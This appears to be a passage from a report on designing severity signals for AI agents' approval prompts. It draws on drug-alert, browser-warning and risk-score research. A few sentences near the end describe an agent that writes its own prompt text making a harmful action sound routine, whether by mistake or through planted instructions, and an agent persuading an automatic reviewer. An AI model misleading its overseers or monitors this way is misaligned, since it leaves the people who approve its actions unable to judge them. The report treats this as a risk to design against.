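### Overrides since then

Prescribers still dismiss most alerts, including those at the top level. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) examined two years of alerts at the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Prescribers overrode 88.2 per cent of the 38,409 alerts that the software classed as "very severe". Combinations of two anti-clotting drugs produced 44 per cent of these alerts, and prescribers overrode 92.4 per cent of those. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by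 Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 per cent of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33 per cent) or adjust the dose (27 per cent).

Many of these overrides were probably correct. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022) checked the alerts for a group of patients against their medical records. Only one alert in eleven justified action before the next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor had already dealt with the interaction or it didn't matter for that patient.

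A high override rate therefore cannot show by itself that people are careless, and a low one cannot show that a signal works. Paterno and Wright both counted how often prescribers heeded alerts, not how often they were right to. A company that measures its approval prompts only by how many actions overseers refuse would likewise not learn whether they refused the right ones.

### Reviewing the four agent actions

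The refinery procedure works for agent actions if the chance of noticing and undoing the harm replaces response time, as it did in the medical grid. The table applies the procedure to the deletion of the dependency folder (a), the reset (b), the invoice file (c) and the production database (d).

| Action | Harm if it goes wrong | Can someone notice and undo it? | Useful response | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
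| (a) | A few minutes' delay | Yes, with one command | None | No prompt |
| (b), no unsaved edits | None | Nothing to undo | None | No prompt |
| (b), two days of unsaved edits | Two days' work | Noticeable, but hard to undo | Save the edits first | Medium |
| (c) | An outsider receives private invoice data | No, once the file has gone | Open the file and send only totals | High |
| (d) | Loss of customer records | Only with a backup the agent cannot reach | Check the rows and the backup | High |

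Case (a) fails the test of a defined response because the overseer has nothing useful to do about it, so the agent should delete the folder without asking and record that it did so. By the same test, the reset needs a prompt only when there is something to save, and the prompt should then offer to save it.

The invoice file is a good candidate for a hard stop. The user asked for totals only, and the agent can still send those, so a block would do almost no harm. Blocking every deletion from a production database would be more like the Philadelphia trial, because some deletions are needed. A customer may have a legal right to have their data erased, or corrupted rows may be causing the outage that the agent is trying to fix. Overseers need a way to approve such deletions that takes more than the click that dismisses an ordinary prompt. If they fail as often as HSE assumes operators do, they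 will still make the wrong decision about one time in ten, so the company should keep a backup that the agent has no permission to delete.

A refinery can review its 2,040 alarms one by one, but an agent can compose commands that nobody has seen before. The team must therefore write rules about consequences, such as "destroys data that has no other copy", and the assessor must apply them to each action as it comes up. The team can test the rules as the IChemE Safety Centre suggests, by replaying a month of logged actions and reading every action rated "high".

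The 5 per cent target carries over less well. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 prompts a month and ten are "high", a share of 1 per cent. If the company stops requiring prompts for 900 trivial actions, the same ten make up 10 per cent of the total. That share exceeds the target, although overseers have far less to read. A better measure is how many "high" prompts each overseer receives in a week, and how many of those, on later inspection, deserved the label.

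## Browser security warnings in words, colour and layout

Like the drug alerts in Boston, web browser warnings and the safety signs on machines and chemicals use colours, symbols and words to show severity. Psychologists have tested how people rate the signs, and browser makers have recorded what people do when a warning interrupts them.

### Signal words and colours

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) publishes the Z535 standards for safety signs and labels. Each sign has a signal word on a coloured panel, and ANSI defines each word by what happens if nobody avoids the hazard.

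| Signal word | Colour | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| DANGER | Red | Death or serious injury will follow |
| WARNING | Orange | Death or serious injury could follow |
| CAUTION | Yellow | Minor or moderate injury could follow |
| NOTICE | Blue | None involving physical injury |

DANGER and WARNING indicate the same severity and differ only in likelihood, so an orange sign may mark a hazard as deadly as a red one. WARNING and CAUTION differ in severity. The scale also fits an agent's actions badly. Deleting a company's customer records, as in (d), would rate only a NOTICE because it injures nobody.

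Few people know the definitions, so researchers have asked how hazardous the words seem. In *Influence of Warning Label Signal Words on Perceived Hazard Level* (Wogalter and colleagues, 1994), 135 students and shoppers rated 16 labels from household products in what they were told was market research. Products seemed more hazardous when the same warning included a signal word. NOTE and DANGER got significantly different ratings, but CAUTION and WARNING did not. An exclamation mark in a triangle had no significant effect. In Jensen and McCammack's *Communicating Severity of Hazard with the Signal Word on a Safety Sign* (2004), 59 students rated severity directly. They rated "Deadly" most severe, followed by "Danger", then "Warning" and "Caution" tied for third, and "Notice" last.

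A review by Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (2002), found that DANGER almost always ranks highest for perceived hazard and NOTICE lowest, with no clear gap between the two words in the middle. The ratings do not seem to depend much on how or where researchers collect them. Hellier's *On the stability of the arousal strength of warning signal words* (2000) found that the scales were stable across measurement techniques and contexts, and *Chinese perceptions of implied hazard for signal words* reports that Chinese and American participants saw similar levels of hazard in a word. A British survey, Hellier, Wright and Edworthy's *Investigating the perceived hazard of warning signal words* (2000), supported the use of signal words in general but called for more research on the specific words that standards recommend.

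Young, Frantz and colleagues (2002) report in *Safety Signs & Labels* that people also interpret the order of the colours red, orange and yellow inconsistently, with the possible exception of red. Most overseers would therefore distinguish only three levels in an approval prompt that used four ANSI-style levels. A designer who used the Plymouth scaling method would discover this before release.

Red can also affect choices when it carries no information. In *Red Color and Risk-Taking Behavior in Online Environments* (Gnambs, Appel and Oeberst, 2015), 383 people chose between options in risky dilemmas on a page with a university logo. They preferred the less risky option more often when the logo was red than when it was grey, but only if both options were at least moderately risky. A red border might likewise make overseers a little more careful without showing them which actions need more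 care.

### Signs that people rate but do not read

Young and colleagues also collected experiments that compared how people responded to ANSI-style signs and plainer ones. In one, 10 per cent of racquetball players wore protective eyewear when a plain black-and-white sign told them to, the same share as when the sign had a signal word and a symbol. In another, 37 people mixed what they believed were hazardous chemicals below a sign about gloves and goggles. None of them looked at the sign before starting, but when they later rated how likely they would be to obey it, the orange WARNING version scored 88 out of 100 and the plain-text version scored 69.

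Unlike a wall sign, an approval prompt is hard to miss. The closest experiment to a prompt used a filing cabinet whose drawers would not open until people removed an ANSI-style label telling them to load the bottom drawer first. Of 84 people, 82 noticed the label and 14 loaded the bottom drawer first, but ten of those 14 had not read any of it. Forcing people to deal with the message evidently made them notice it without making them read it. Measuring only compliance would also have wrongly counted those ten people as informed by the label.

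None of these experiments was designed to test the ANSI standard, and some of the signs differed from it in their details. The results still suggest caution about the severity ratings that designers collect, because people may sincerely report that a label would change their behaviour and then never look at it.

A warning's message seems to affect understanding more than its signal word does. Wogalter and colleagues recommend stating consequences explicitly, such as "Severe lung injury can result" instead of "You could be injured". Experiments have linked explicit wording to better understanding of the hazard, higher perceived severity and a stronger intention to be careful. For an AI command that deletes data, the equivalent would be "Deletes 40,000 customer records; the last backup is three days old" instead of "This command may be dangerous".

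### 25 million browser warnings

Browsers interrupt people with full-page warnings about three main dangers. A malware warning means the site may infect the computer, and a phishing warning means it may be trying to trick visitors out of passwords or money. A certificate is a site's digital proof of identity, and a certificate warning, often called an SSL warning after the older name of the encryption method, means the browser cannot confirm that it has reached the real site. An attacker on the network may be impersonating the site, or its owner may have let the certificate expire.

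*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to 25.4 million of these warnings in Firefox and Chrome during normal browsing. The data came from people who had agreed to share usage statistics. The table gives the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
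| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

At home, most people heeded five of the six warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had found click-through rates of 50 to 100 per cent for many certificate warnings, and security experts had concluded that people ignore warnings. But in one of those studies, more than 40 per cent of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task.

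The accuracy of the warnings probably explains much of the difference between the rows. Google's list of malware and phishing sites produced almost no false alarms, whereas harmless but badly configured sites often trigger certificate warnings. People heeded the more reliable warnings more often, as the research on false alarms predicts.

The 37-point gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings is harder to explain. Chrome refused to open certain important sites, such as PayPal, when their certificates failed, so its users never had the chance to heed an ordinary warning there. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

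Firefox also remembered people's decisions, while Chrome did not. If someone turns back from one site with a bad certificate but visits a second such site nine times, Firefox shows two warnings and records a click-through rate of 50 per cent. Chrome shows ten and records 90 per cent for the same behaviour. Approval prompts have the same problem. An agent that offers "don't ask again" removes easy approvals from its statistics, so its approval rate can't be compared directly with that of an agent that asks every time.

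### How much of the gap was design?

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested the effect of design by showing some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's certificate warning. Those users clicked through 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.9 per cent for Chrome's own warning, so design accounted for about 12 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The real Firefox warning ended with a further dialog, and 15 per cent of the people who reached it went no further. Counting that dialog as part of the design would add about eight points, so design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap.

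Changing the pictures and colours had little or no effect on how often users clicked through the warnings. Chrome's warning had click-through rates of 68.9 per cent with a picture of a policeman, 66.5 per cent with a criminal and 68.8 per cent with a red traffic light. Restyling the copy of Firefox's warning in Google's colours, or removing its human figure, changed the rate by less than half a percentage point. Felt and colleagues suspect that the wording, the layout or the choice of default button made the difference, but they did not test these separately.

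An extra click barely helped either. Of the people who clicked "I Understand the Risks", 98 per cent also clicked the button it revealed. Firefox's final dialog, which showed more technical information, was a stronger deterrent. A second "Are you sure?" on an approval prompt would probably achieve as little as the extra click, unless it gave the overseer something new to consider.

Naming the specific problem in a warning's main text seems to affect whether people click through. Chrome named the certificate problem there, and click-through rates ranged from 57 per cent for expired certificates to 82 per cent for certificates from an unknown issuer. Firefox named it only in the final dialog, where people confirmed at similar rates whatever the problem was. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6 per cent of Chrome's certificate warnings.

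### Safer choices without better understanding

*Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes how Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to help people understand the danger or, failing that, to get them to choose the safe option anyway. The new text had no technical terms and a reading level of about sixth grade, down from eleventh. Its heading was "Your connection is not private", and it listed passwords, messages and credit cards as examples of what attackers might steal.

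The designers rejected ANSI's signal words because they could not tell whether a failed certificate put anyone at risk of physical harm. They kept red backgrounds for malware and phishing warnings, which are more serious and more reliable, and gave the certificate warning a grey background with a red lock. A bright blue button took people back to safety. To continue, people had to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link. The designers call this opinionated design because the layout steers people towards one of the choices.

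A survey tested how well people understood pictures of Chrome's old and new warnings and those of three other browsers. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, with two possible answers: malware on the computer or a hacker reading the email. Only 38 per cent of people who saw Chrome's old text correctly chose the hacker. With the new text, 49 per cent did, which is no better than guessing. For comparison, ANSI's standard requires that 85 per cent of the public understand a safety symbol.

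Another question was what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on Facebook. Of those who read the new text, 12 per cent chose the intended answer, photos that friends had posted. Three-quarters chose "all of the above", which included bank statements and documents on their own computer, so they thought the harm would reach much further than it could. Participants judged likelihood better, rating an attack as more probable on a banking site than on a film site, but they did this equally well with every text.

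The designers tested behaviour separately, on people using early versions of Chrome.

| Text | Design | Chose the safe option |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Almost all of the increase in safe choices came from the layout. The new text alone raised their share by about one percentage point, although people understood it slightly better than the old text. The yellow version did worse than the grey one, even though yellow ranks above grey on any hazard scale. After Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014, the share of safe choices rose from 37 to 62 per cent, and it was still 61 per cent around the end of the year.

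In signal detection terms, the redesign made people more likely to treat a warning as dangerous. The results don't show whether it also made them better at telling an attack from a false alarm, because Felt and colleagues did not know which warnings came from real attacks. If 20 of 1,000 certificate warnings came from real attacks, and the new layout raised safe choices by 27 percentage points for attacks and false alarms alike, it would keep people away from about five more attacks and about 265 more harmless sites.

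This may be reasonable for a browser, because giving up a web page usually does little harm and a stolen password can do a lot. It is a poor model for a severity signal. If the aim is correct perception, a prompt fails when the overseer refuses an action for the wrong reason, even if refusing is right. An overseer who only knows that the blue button is recommended cannot tell that saving the edits first would make the reset in (b) harmless. Pressure can also backfire. In an earlier laboratory study, some people who could not work out how to bypass Firefox's warning asked to use a different browser, and an annoyed overseer may likewise switch to a mode with no prompts.

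### Habituation and warnings that change

The redesigned warning kept its effect for months, but most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month. The result is therefore weak evidence about how an overseer would respond to dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

Akhawe and Felt's data weakly suggest that people dismiss a warning more readily when they see it often. The unknown-issuer problem caused 56 per cent of Chrome's certificate warnings, and people dismissed these warnings most often and fastest. About half of the decisions to continue came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates, which caused 18 per cent of warnings. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. However, a site with an unknown issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors may have had good reason to expect it, while an expired certificate comes as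 a surprise.

In an experiment published in 2015, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues at Brigham Young University looked for habituation more directly by repeatedly showing people the same security warnings in an MRI scanner. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling. It fell much less for "polymorphic" warnings, which changed their appearance between viewings.

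The group later followed people for longer. Over five days of scanning and eye tracking, attention to the warnings declined but partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded warnings about risky permissions less and less. This decline was considerably slower among those who saw warnings whose appearance changed. The field experiment matters more for approval prompts, because scans can show that someone is still processing an image but not that they have understood it.

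Changing a prompt's appearance to keep people alert conflicts with using appearance to show severity. If a border is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, its colour can't also mean "high". A designer could vary the position of the text or the layout of the box while keeping the severity colours and words fixed. Even then, novelty would draw as much attention to trivial prompts as to serious ones.

### Chromium's case against permission prompts

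Websites also ask permission to use things such as a visitor's camera, microphone or location. These requests resemble an agent's approval prompts more closely than security warnings do, because usually nothing has gone wrong. Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from the open-source project behind Chrome, argues that browsers have relied too much on permission requests.

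According to Chromium's guidance, people think about what they want to do, while permission prompts describe technical capabilities. The risk may have no visible connection with the request. For example, a site that requests access to the fonts on a computer could use the list of installed fonts to recognise that computer again. Few people could guess this from the word "fonts", and a prompt that interrupts a task has no room to explain it. Chromium advises that a capability whose workings, purpose or risks are hard to understand probably should not depend on a prompt.

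Prompts work better for the camera, microphone, location and notifications. People can judge whether a site needs these, they know roughly how a site could abuse them, and they can usually see when one is in use. Chromium also suggests that a prompt is worth showing if some people reasonably accept the request and others reasonably decline it.

Browsers have replaced some yes-or-no questions with choices that are part of the task. To connect a Bluetooth device, people select it from a list, and the site gets access only to that device. To upload a document, they pick a file instead of giving the site access to the whole disk. Chromium also recommends permissions that last for a single use and buttons, such as "Use microphone", whose text the site cannot alter. The fixed text protects against sites that tell visitors to click "allow" to prove they are not robots.

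By these standards, the deletion in (d) is reasonable to ask about, since most overseers know what losing customer data would mean. The file in (c) is like the fonts, because what makes it dangerous is missing from the request. A file picker alone would not be enough, since the overseer would probably select report.csv. It would also have to show that the file contains raw invoice rows and offer the totals as an alternative.

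### What carries over to agent prompts

People see both browser warnings and agent prompts while busy with something else, and have to judge a technical risk from a few lines of text, usually when there is no danger. The findings about signal words, hidden details and empty extra clicks should therefore apply to agent prompts too. Technical skill may not protect overseers. On Linux, which attracts technically skilled people, Firefox users clicked through 35 per cent of phishing warnings, compared with 9 per cent on Windows, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. For Chrome's malware warning, however, Windows users had the higher rate.

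Opinionated design transfers less well to agents. Chrome can highlight the same button on every certificate warning because turning back is nearly always safe, but the best answer to an agent's prompt depends on the action. Refusing to delete the dependency folder in (a) only delays work that the overseer asked for. If every prompt recommended refusal, overseers would soon learn to ignore the recommendation. The technique suits cases where the assessor knows of a better option. In (b), for example, the prompt could highlight "Save edits, then reset".

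Google could also write its warning once and test it on thousands of people before release. An agent's prompts to its overseer describe new actions all the time, so a company can test only the template. If the agent fills in the template itself, it can make a harmful action sound routine, either by mistake or because someone planted instructions in the material it reads. The interface should therefore generate the severity line from facts it has checked independently, such as how many rows a command would delete and when the last backup was made.

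## Wrong risk scores shown to human decision-makers

A clear severity label can still be wrong, because the assessor misjudged the action or used faulty data. The overseer is then the last person who can catch the mistake. Research on computer advice describes two opposite ways people fail. In automation bias, people follow the advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. They miss dangers the system failed to flag (errors of omission) or act on false flags (errors of commission). In algorithm aversion, people ignore the advice even when it is good, often after seeing the system make a mistake.

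Researchers can't ethically show child protection staff false risk scores to see how they respond. But a software fault in Pennsylvania did show staff wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the consequences.

### The fault at the Allegheny County hotline

Call workers at Allegheny County's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records to predict whether a child would be removed from home or reported again. It displayed a score from 1 to 20 for each report. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18 for any child, the screen also labelled the investigation mandatory, and call workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

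Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it calculated some scores as if part of a family's history did not exist. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but a few were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports on which call workers had a free choice.

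Staff clearly paid attention to the tool. They still investigated about 45 per cent of reports, probably because they had no capacity for more, but they chose more of the high-risk ones. Of the reports whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, they investigated 58 per cent before the tool was introduced and 71 per cent afterwards.

They followed the label less often when it was wrong, though. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those given the label by mistake. The first figure includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correctly and wrongly labelled reports was wider than nine points. Some of the families investigated after a mistaken label may have needed it anyway, since a score of 16 or 17 is still high.

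Staff were better at catching scores that were too low, as the reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 show.

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Staff investigated | Investigations that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The last column matters because the recalculated score is only another prediction. Social workers who visited the families found reason to help far more often where the displayed score had been too low, so the call workers had noticed real signs of need. The call workers did much less to correct scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

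Staff investigated about the same share of the reports that should have been mandatory whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. This is puzzling because, if the tool had caused the rise from 58 to 71 per cent, scores that were too low should have kept the share down. Large errors were rare, so the figures for those reports may simply be imprecise.

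De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well mainly because they could still hear the caller's account and open the records themselves. When the tool wrongly counted no earlier reports about a family, a call worker could see those reports in the file. All of the staff had also learned the job without a score. The study can't separate these causes, and people hired later might do worse. It's also unclear whether an explanation beside the score would have helped. Staff might have used it to spot the false zeros, or they might have decided they didn't need to open the file.

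An overseer has the same chance only if they see some evidence that the assessor's error did not affect. If the prompt for (c) shows only the file name and recipient, which are all the assessor looked at, the overseer has no basis for correcting the rating.

### Overruling the right scores

Letting people overrule a score helps only if they overrule wrong scores more often than right ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90 per cent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so good overrides are possible but uncommon, at least for forecasts of what a defendant will do. Allegheny's call workers had an easier task in one respect, because the fault concerned facts they could look up.

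Recordings from another child welfare office show how people persuade themselves to disregard a risk score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports. Randomly chosen teams could look at a score from 1 to 20 after forming an initial view.

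Teams never questioned a score that agreed with their own judgement. When a score disagreed, they usually discounted it, saying for instance that the tool gave too much weight to old reports or to a parent's drinking. Some of this reasoning rested on the false assumption that parents' criminal records affected the score. Scores in the middle of the scale had no influence, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the probability of removal from home, which was below 5 per cent for scores under 9 and 35 per cent for a score of 20, but the teams discussed only the scores.

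Eiermann and colleagues found just two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had meant to dismiss a report but took it up because its score was high.

Showing the score late protects a team from wrong scores but also stops it from using correct ones to fix its own mistakes. Nobody examines an error that the team and the tool both make. The evidence comes from one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the staff knew researchers were recording them. Still, a designer who plans to show overseers a number from 1 to 20 should expect them to ignore most of the scale.

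### Judges on either side of a cut-off

It is hard to tell how much a risk score itself affects a decision, because high-risk cases differ from low-risk ones in many other ways. Comparing offenders just above and just below the cut-off between two risk categories reduces this problem. Offenders one point apart are almost alike, so if courts treat them very differently, the category is probably the reason.

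*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) applied this test to Virginia, where courts began using risk scores for some sentences in the early 2000s. Nonviolent offenders who scored just below a cut-off were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. They were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. For sex offenders, a score above a cut-off raised the top of the recommended sentencing range. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below, and their sentences were 34 per cent longer.

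These are large effects for a difference of one point, but the category did not determine the outcome. Fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for an alternative got one, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They were also lenient towards young offenders, whom the tool rated as high risk because of their age. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so these judges may have understood the risk and been lenient anyway because of the offenders' youth.

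The Virginia cut-offs changed both the offender's category and the advice to the judge, but a Kentucky reform changed the advice without changing the risk predictions. Kentucky judges already received a risk prediction for each defendant. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that the share of such lenient decisions rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about half.

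Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with the legislators behind it if a released defendant commits a crime. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. A "low risk" label on an approval prompt could similarly give an employee someone else to blame, so the employee might approve a dangerous action despite privately doubting the label.

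In 2012 Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied sentences in Maryland for which officials had miscalculated the recommended term. Albright reports that errors in both directions affected the sentences. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges accepted recommendations that were too lenient for violent offences more readily than ones that were too harsh. By contrast, call workers in Allegheny corrected the low scores. They could see the missing history, and may have feared overlooking an abused child more than making a needless visit. Which errors people catch seems to depend on the evidence they have and what they fear, so a company can't assume that its overseers will catch the dangerous ones.

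Asking people whether a score influences them is not much help. In interviews for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), some judges said they disregarded the scores or never looked at the recommendations, while one described deferring to them at the extremes. The judges may be right about themselves, but people can change how they decide without noticing.

### How a displayed risk changes the weight of risk

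A risk score is meant to improve someone's estimate of p, the likelihood of harm, without changing how they make the rest of the decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested that assumption with 2,140 people recruited online. Half considered criminal defendants awaiting trial, and half considered applicants for government home improvement loans. In each setting, only some people saw a computer's risk estimate.

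A quarter of the participants estimated the risk of each case, and the rest decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the loan. Green and Chen kept the tasks separate because asking for an estimate would have made people think about risk. They used the average estimate for each case as a stand-in for what the other participants believed the risk to be.

In the loan setting, the computer's estimates lowered the perceived risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent on average and made people's own estimates more accurate. The rejection rate stayed almost the same, at 22.1 per cent without the computer's estimates and 23.1 per cent with them, although the drop in perceived risk should have reduced it sharply. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent, the chance of rejection was 8.7 per cent without the computer's estimate and 18.8 per cent with it.

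Green and Chen's fitted equations translate roughly into the approval rule, B > p × H. Without the computer's estimate, people were equally likely to approve or reject a loan when they perceived the risk of default as about 69 per cent. With the estimate, that point fell to about 52 per cent. They behaved as if the harm of a default had grown by about a third relative to the benefit of the loan, though nobody had told them anything new about either.

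The effect was different for defendants. The point at which detention became as likely as release stayed near 45 per cent, but decisions became more sensitive to perceived risk. Seeing an estimate made people 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain someone whose risk they perceived as 30 per cent, and 8.7 points more likely to detain someone whose risk they perceived as 60 per cent. Green and Chen don't know why the effect differed between settings, but they suggest that people already think about risk when they consider bail, and less so when they consider government aid.

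Participants seemed unaware of the change. Those who had seen the computer's estimates expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, even though they were giving it more weight. They were lay people making imaginary decisions, so professionals may respond differently. But if the same effect occurs with approval prompts, a correct "low risk" label on a routine command could make overseers more reluctant to approve it than no label would, just by bringing risk to mind.

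### The cost of understated and overstated labels

Suppose an action would bring a benefit of $100 and has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm. Under the approval rule, the break-even loss is $100 divided by 0.01, or $10,000, and the overseer should refuse if the harm would cost more. The table shows what happens when a label is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| | Understated label | Overstated label |
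|---|---|---|
| True loss if harm occurs | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Loss suggested by the label | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| True expected loss | $500 | $50 |
| Expected loss according to the label | $50 | $500 |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Approve |
| Decision according to the label | Approve | Refuse |
| Average cost of the wrong decision | $400 | $50 |

The understated label costs eight times as much. An unnecessary refusal costs at most the benefit the overseer gives up, here $100, but the cost of an unwise approval has no such limit. A badly wrong label can also be harmless. If it put the $50,000 loss at $20,000, the overseer would still refuse, because both figures are above the break-even point.

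The assessor usually can't locate that point because it depends on how much the action benefits the overseer. If the action in the first column were worth $1,000 to the overseer, approval would become the right choice. This is a reason to state the size of the possible loss and leave the decision to the overseer. Advice to approve or refuse assumes a benefit that the assessor may know nothing about, and, as in Kentucky, it may sway people even when it adds no information.

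The two errors also lead overseers to form different habits. An overseer who approves the understated action sees no harm 99 times in 100, and each uneventful approval seems to confirm the label. A hundred such approvals bring in $10,000 and cause $50,000 of damage on average, but the chance that none of them causes an accident is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. More than a third of overseers would therefore see only the gains, and would learn to stop checking anything labelled "low".

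Labels that overstate risk are at first a small annoyance. The overseer refuses the action, the work stops, and nobody finds out whether the action would have been harmless. Eventually someone with a deadline approves an action with an overstated label, and nearly always nothing bad happens. That person then starts to discount "high" labels (the cry-wolf effect) and may approve an action that is correctly labelled "high" and puts $50,000 at risk.

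Checking every "low" label is worthwhile only if each check is quick. Suppose one "low" label in 100 is wrongly given to the $50,000 action, and a check would always reveal the error. Checking then saves $400 once in 100 prompts, an average of $4 per prompt. If the overseer's time costs $60 an hour, a check is worth up to four minutes. If the assessor improves until only one "low" label in 1,000 is wrong, a check is worth only 24 seconds, and a sensible overseer will skip any that takes longer. A better assessor therefore makes fewer errors but gives people less reason to look for them. The company can keep checks worthwhile by making them quicker.

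### Warnings attached to AI answers

Many chatbots always display a notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it reduces their trust in the wrong ones more. If it reduces trust in both equally, people avoid some errors but also reject some good advice.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues compared a brief notice of this kind with fuller warnings about using chatbots for health information (*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, 2026). They randomly assigned 500 people to see the notice or one of four sets of cards describing the risks. Some sets were specific to health, and some explained how language models come to make errors. Everyone then looked at the same sample conversations.

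The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people who saw only the notice trusted AI more than the average person who saw the cards. The health-specific cards lowered trust further. But overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. People who knew more about AI became more confident, while those who dislike analytical thinking became less so.

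The loss of trust seemed to depend somewhat on the task. The cards changed people's preference between a chatbot and ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with an impairment, but people still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship. However, participants didn't have to accept or reject particular answers, so the experiment couldn't measure whether the cards helped anyone spot a wrong one. Someone who feels confident about relying on AI may still be mistaken.

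More specific warnings might do better. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool for two weeks. The tool used a second language model, by default from another company, to check each answer for problems such as unjustified certainty or flattery. It marked answers where it found a problem, and users could click to see the type of problem, a risk level and the passage concerned. Nearly all users said they had become more aware of possible harms, and a few reported changing how they wrote to the chatbot, but the researchers found no clear change in behaviour overall. The study may have been too small and too short to detect a modest effect, and the tool was deliberately easy to ignore.

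Correcting the answer may work better than warning about it. In a small trial of a system that tracks users' trust, corrections reduced excessive trust in all six observed cases (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026, *CRiDiT*). This is encouraging but very little evidence.

Zhou and colleagues review earlier research that found better results for confidence displays, which show how sure a system is of a particular answer. These displays can bring trust closer to the system's real accuracy and reduce excessive reliance. Explanations, by contrast, have often made people rely on advice more without helping them tell good advice from bad. Confidence displays plausibly work better than standing notices because they change from one answer to the next. On an approval prompt, the notice "This agent can make mistakes" would appear above the deletions in both (a) and (d). "Could not confirm that a backup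 exists" would appear only where it was true, and would give the overseer something to check.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, especially when the system provides information or recommendations for a human decision.

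Awareness is a modest aim, since people who used the browser tool became more aware of AI's faults without clearly changing what they did. Having the records and the authority to disagree probably helped the call workers in Allegheny County. A company that met Article 14 with only a training slide about automation bias would neglect the more important duties of making the output interpretable and easy to overrule. The article does not mention algorithm aversion, so it offers no protection against overseers who dismiss correct warnings.

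High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many applications in policing and the courts. The article would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not a coding agent that tidies a developer's files. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies can check the current text for the date that applies to them.

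## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code's manual mode asks the overseer to approve most commands without indicating how severe they are. Anthropic has published figures on how people answer, which can be used to assess how well overseers judge severity with almost no help from the interface.

### What the overseer sees

In the standard prompt, only the one-line description and the command itself can show how severe an action is. The agent writes the description, so if it misunderstands what it is about to delete, it will probably describe the deletion wrongly too. Anthropic withholds these descriptions from its automatic reviewer because the agent might use them to persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, but the human overseer still reads them.

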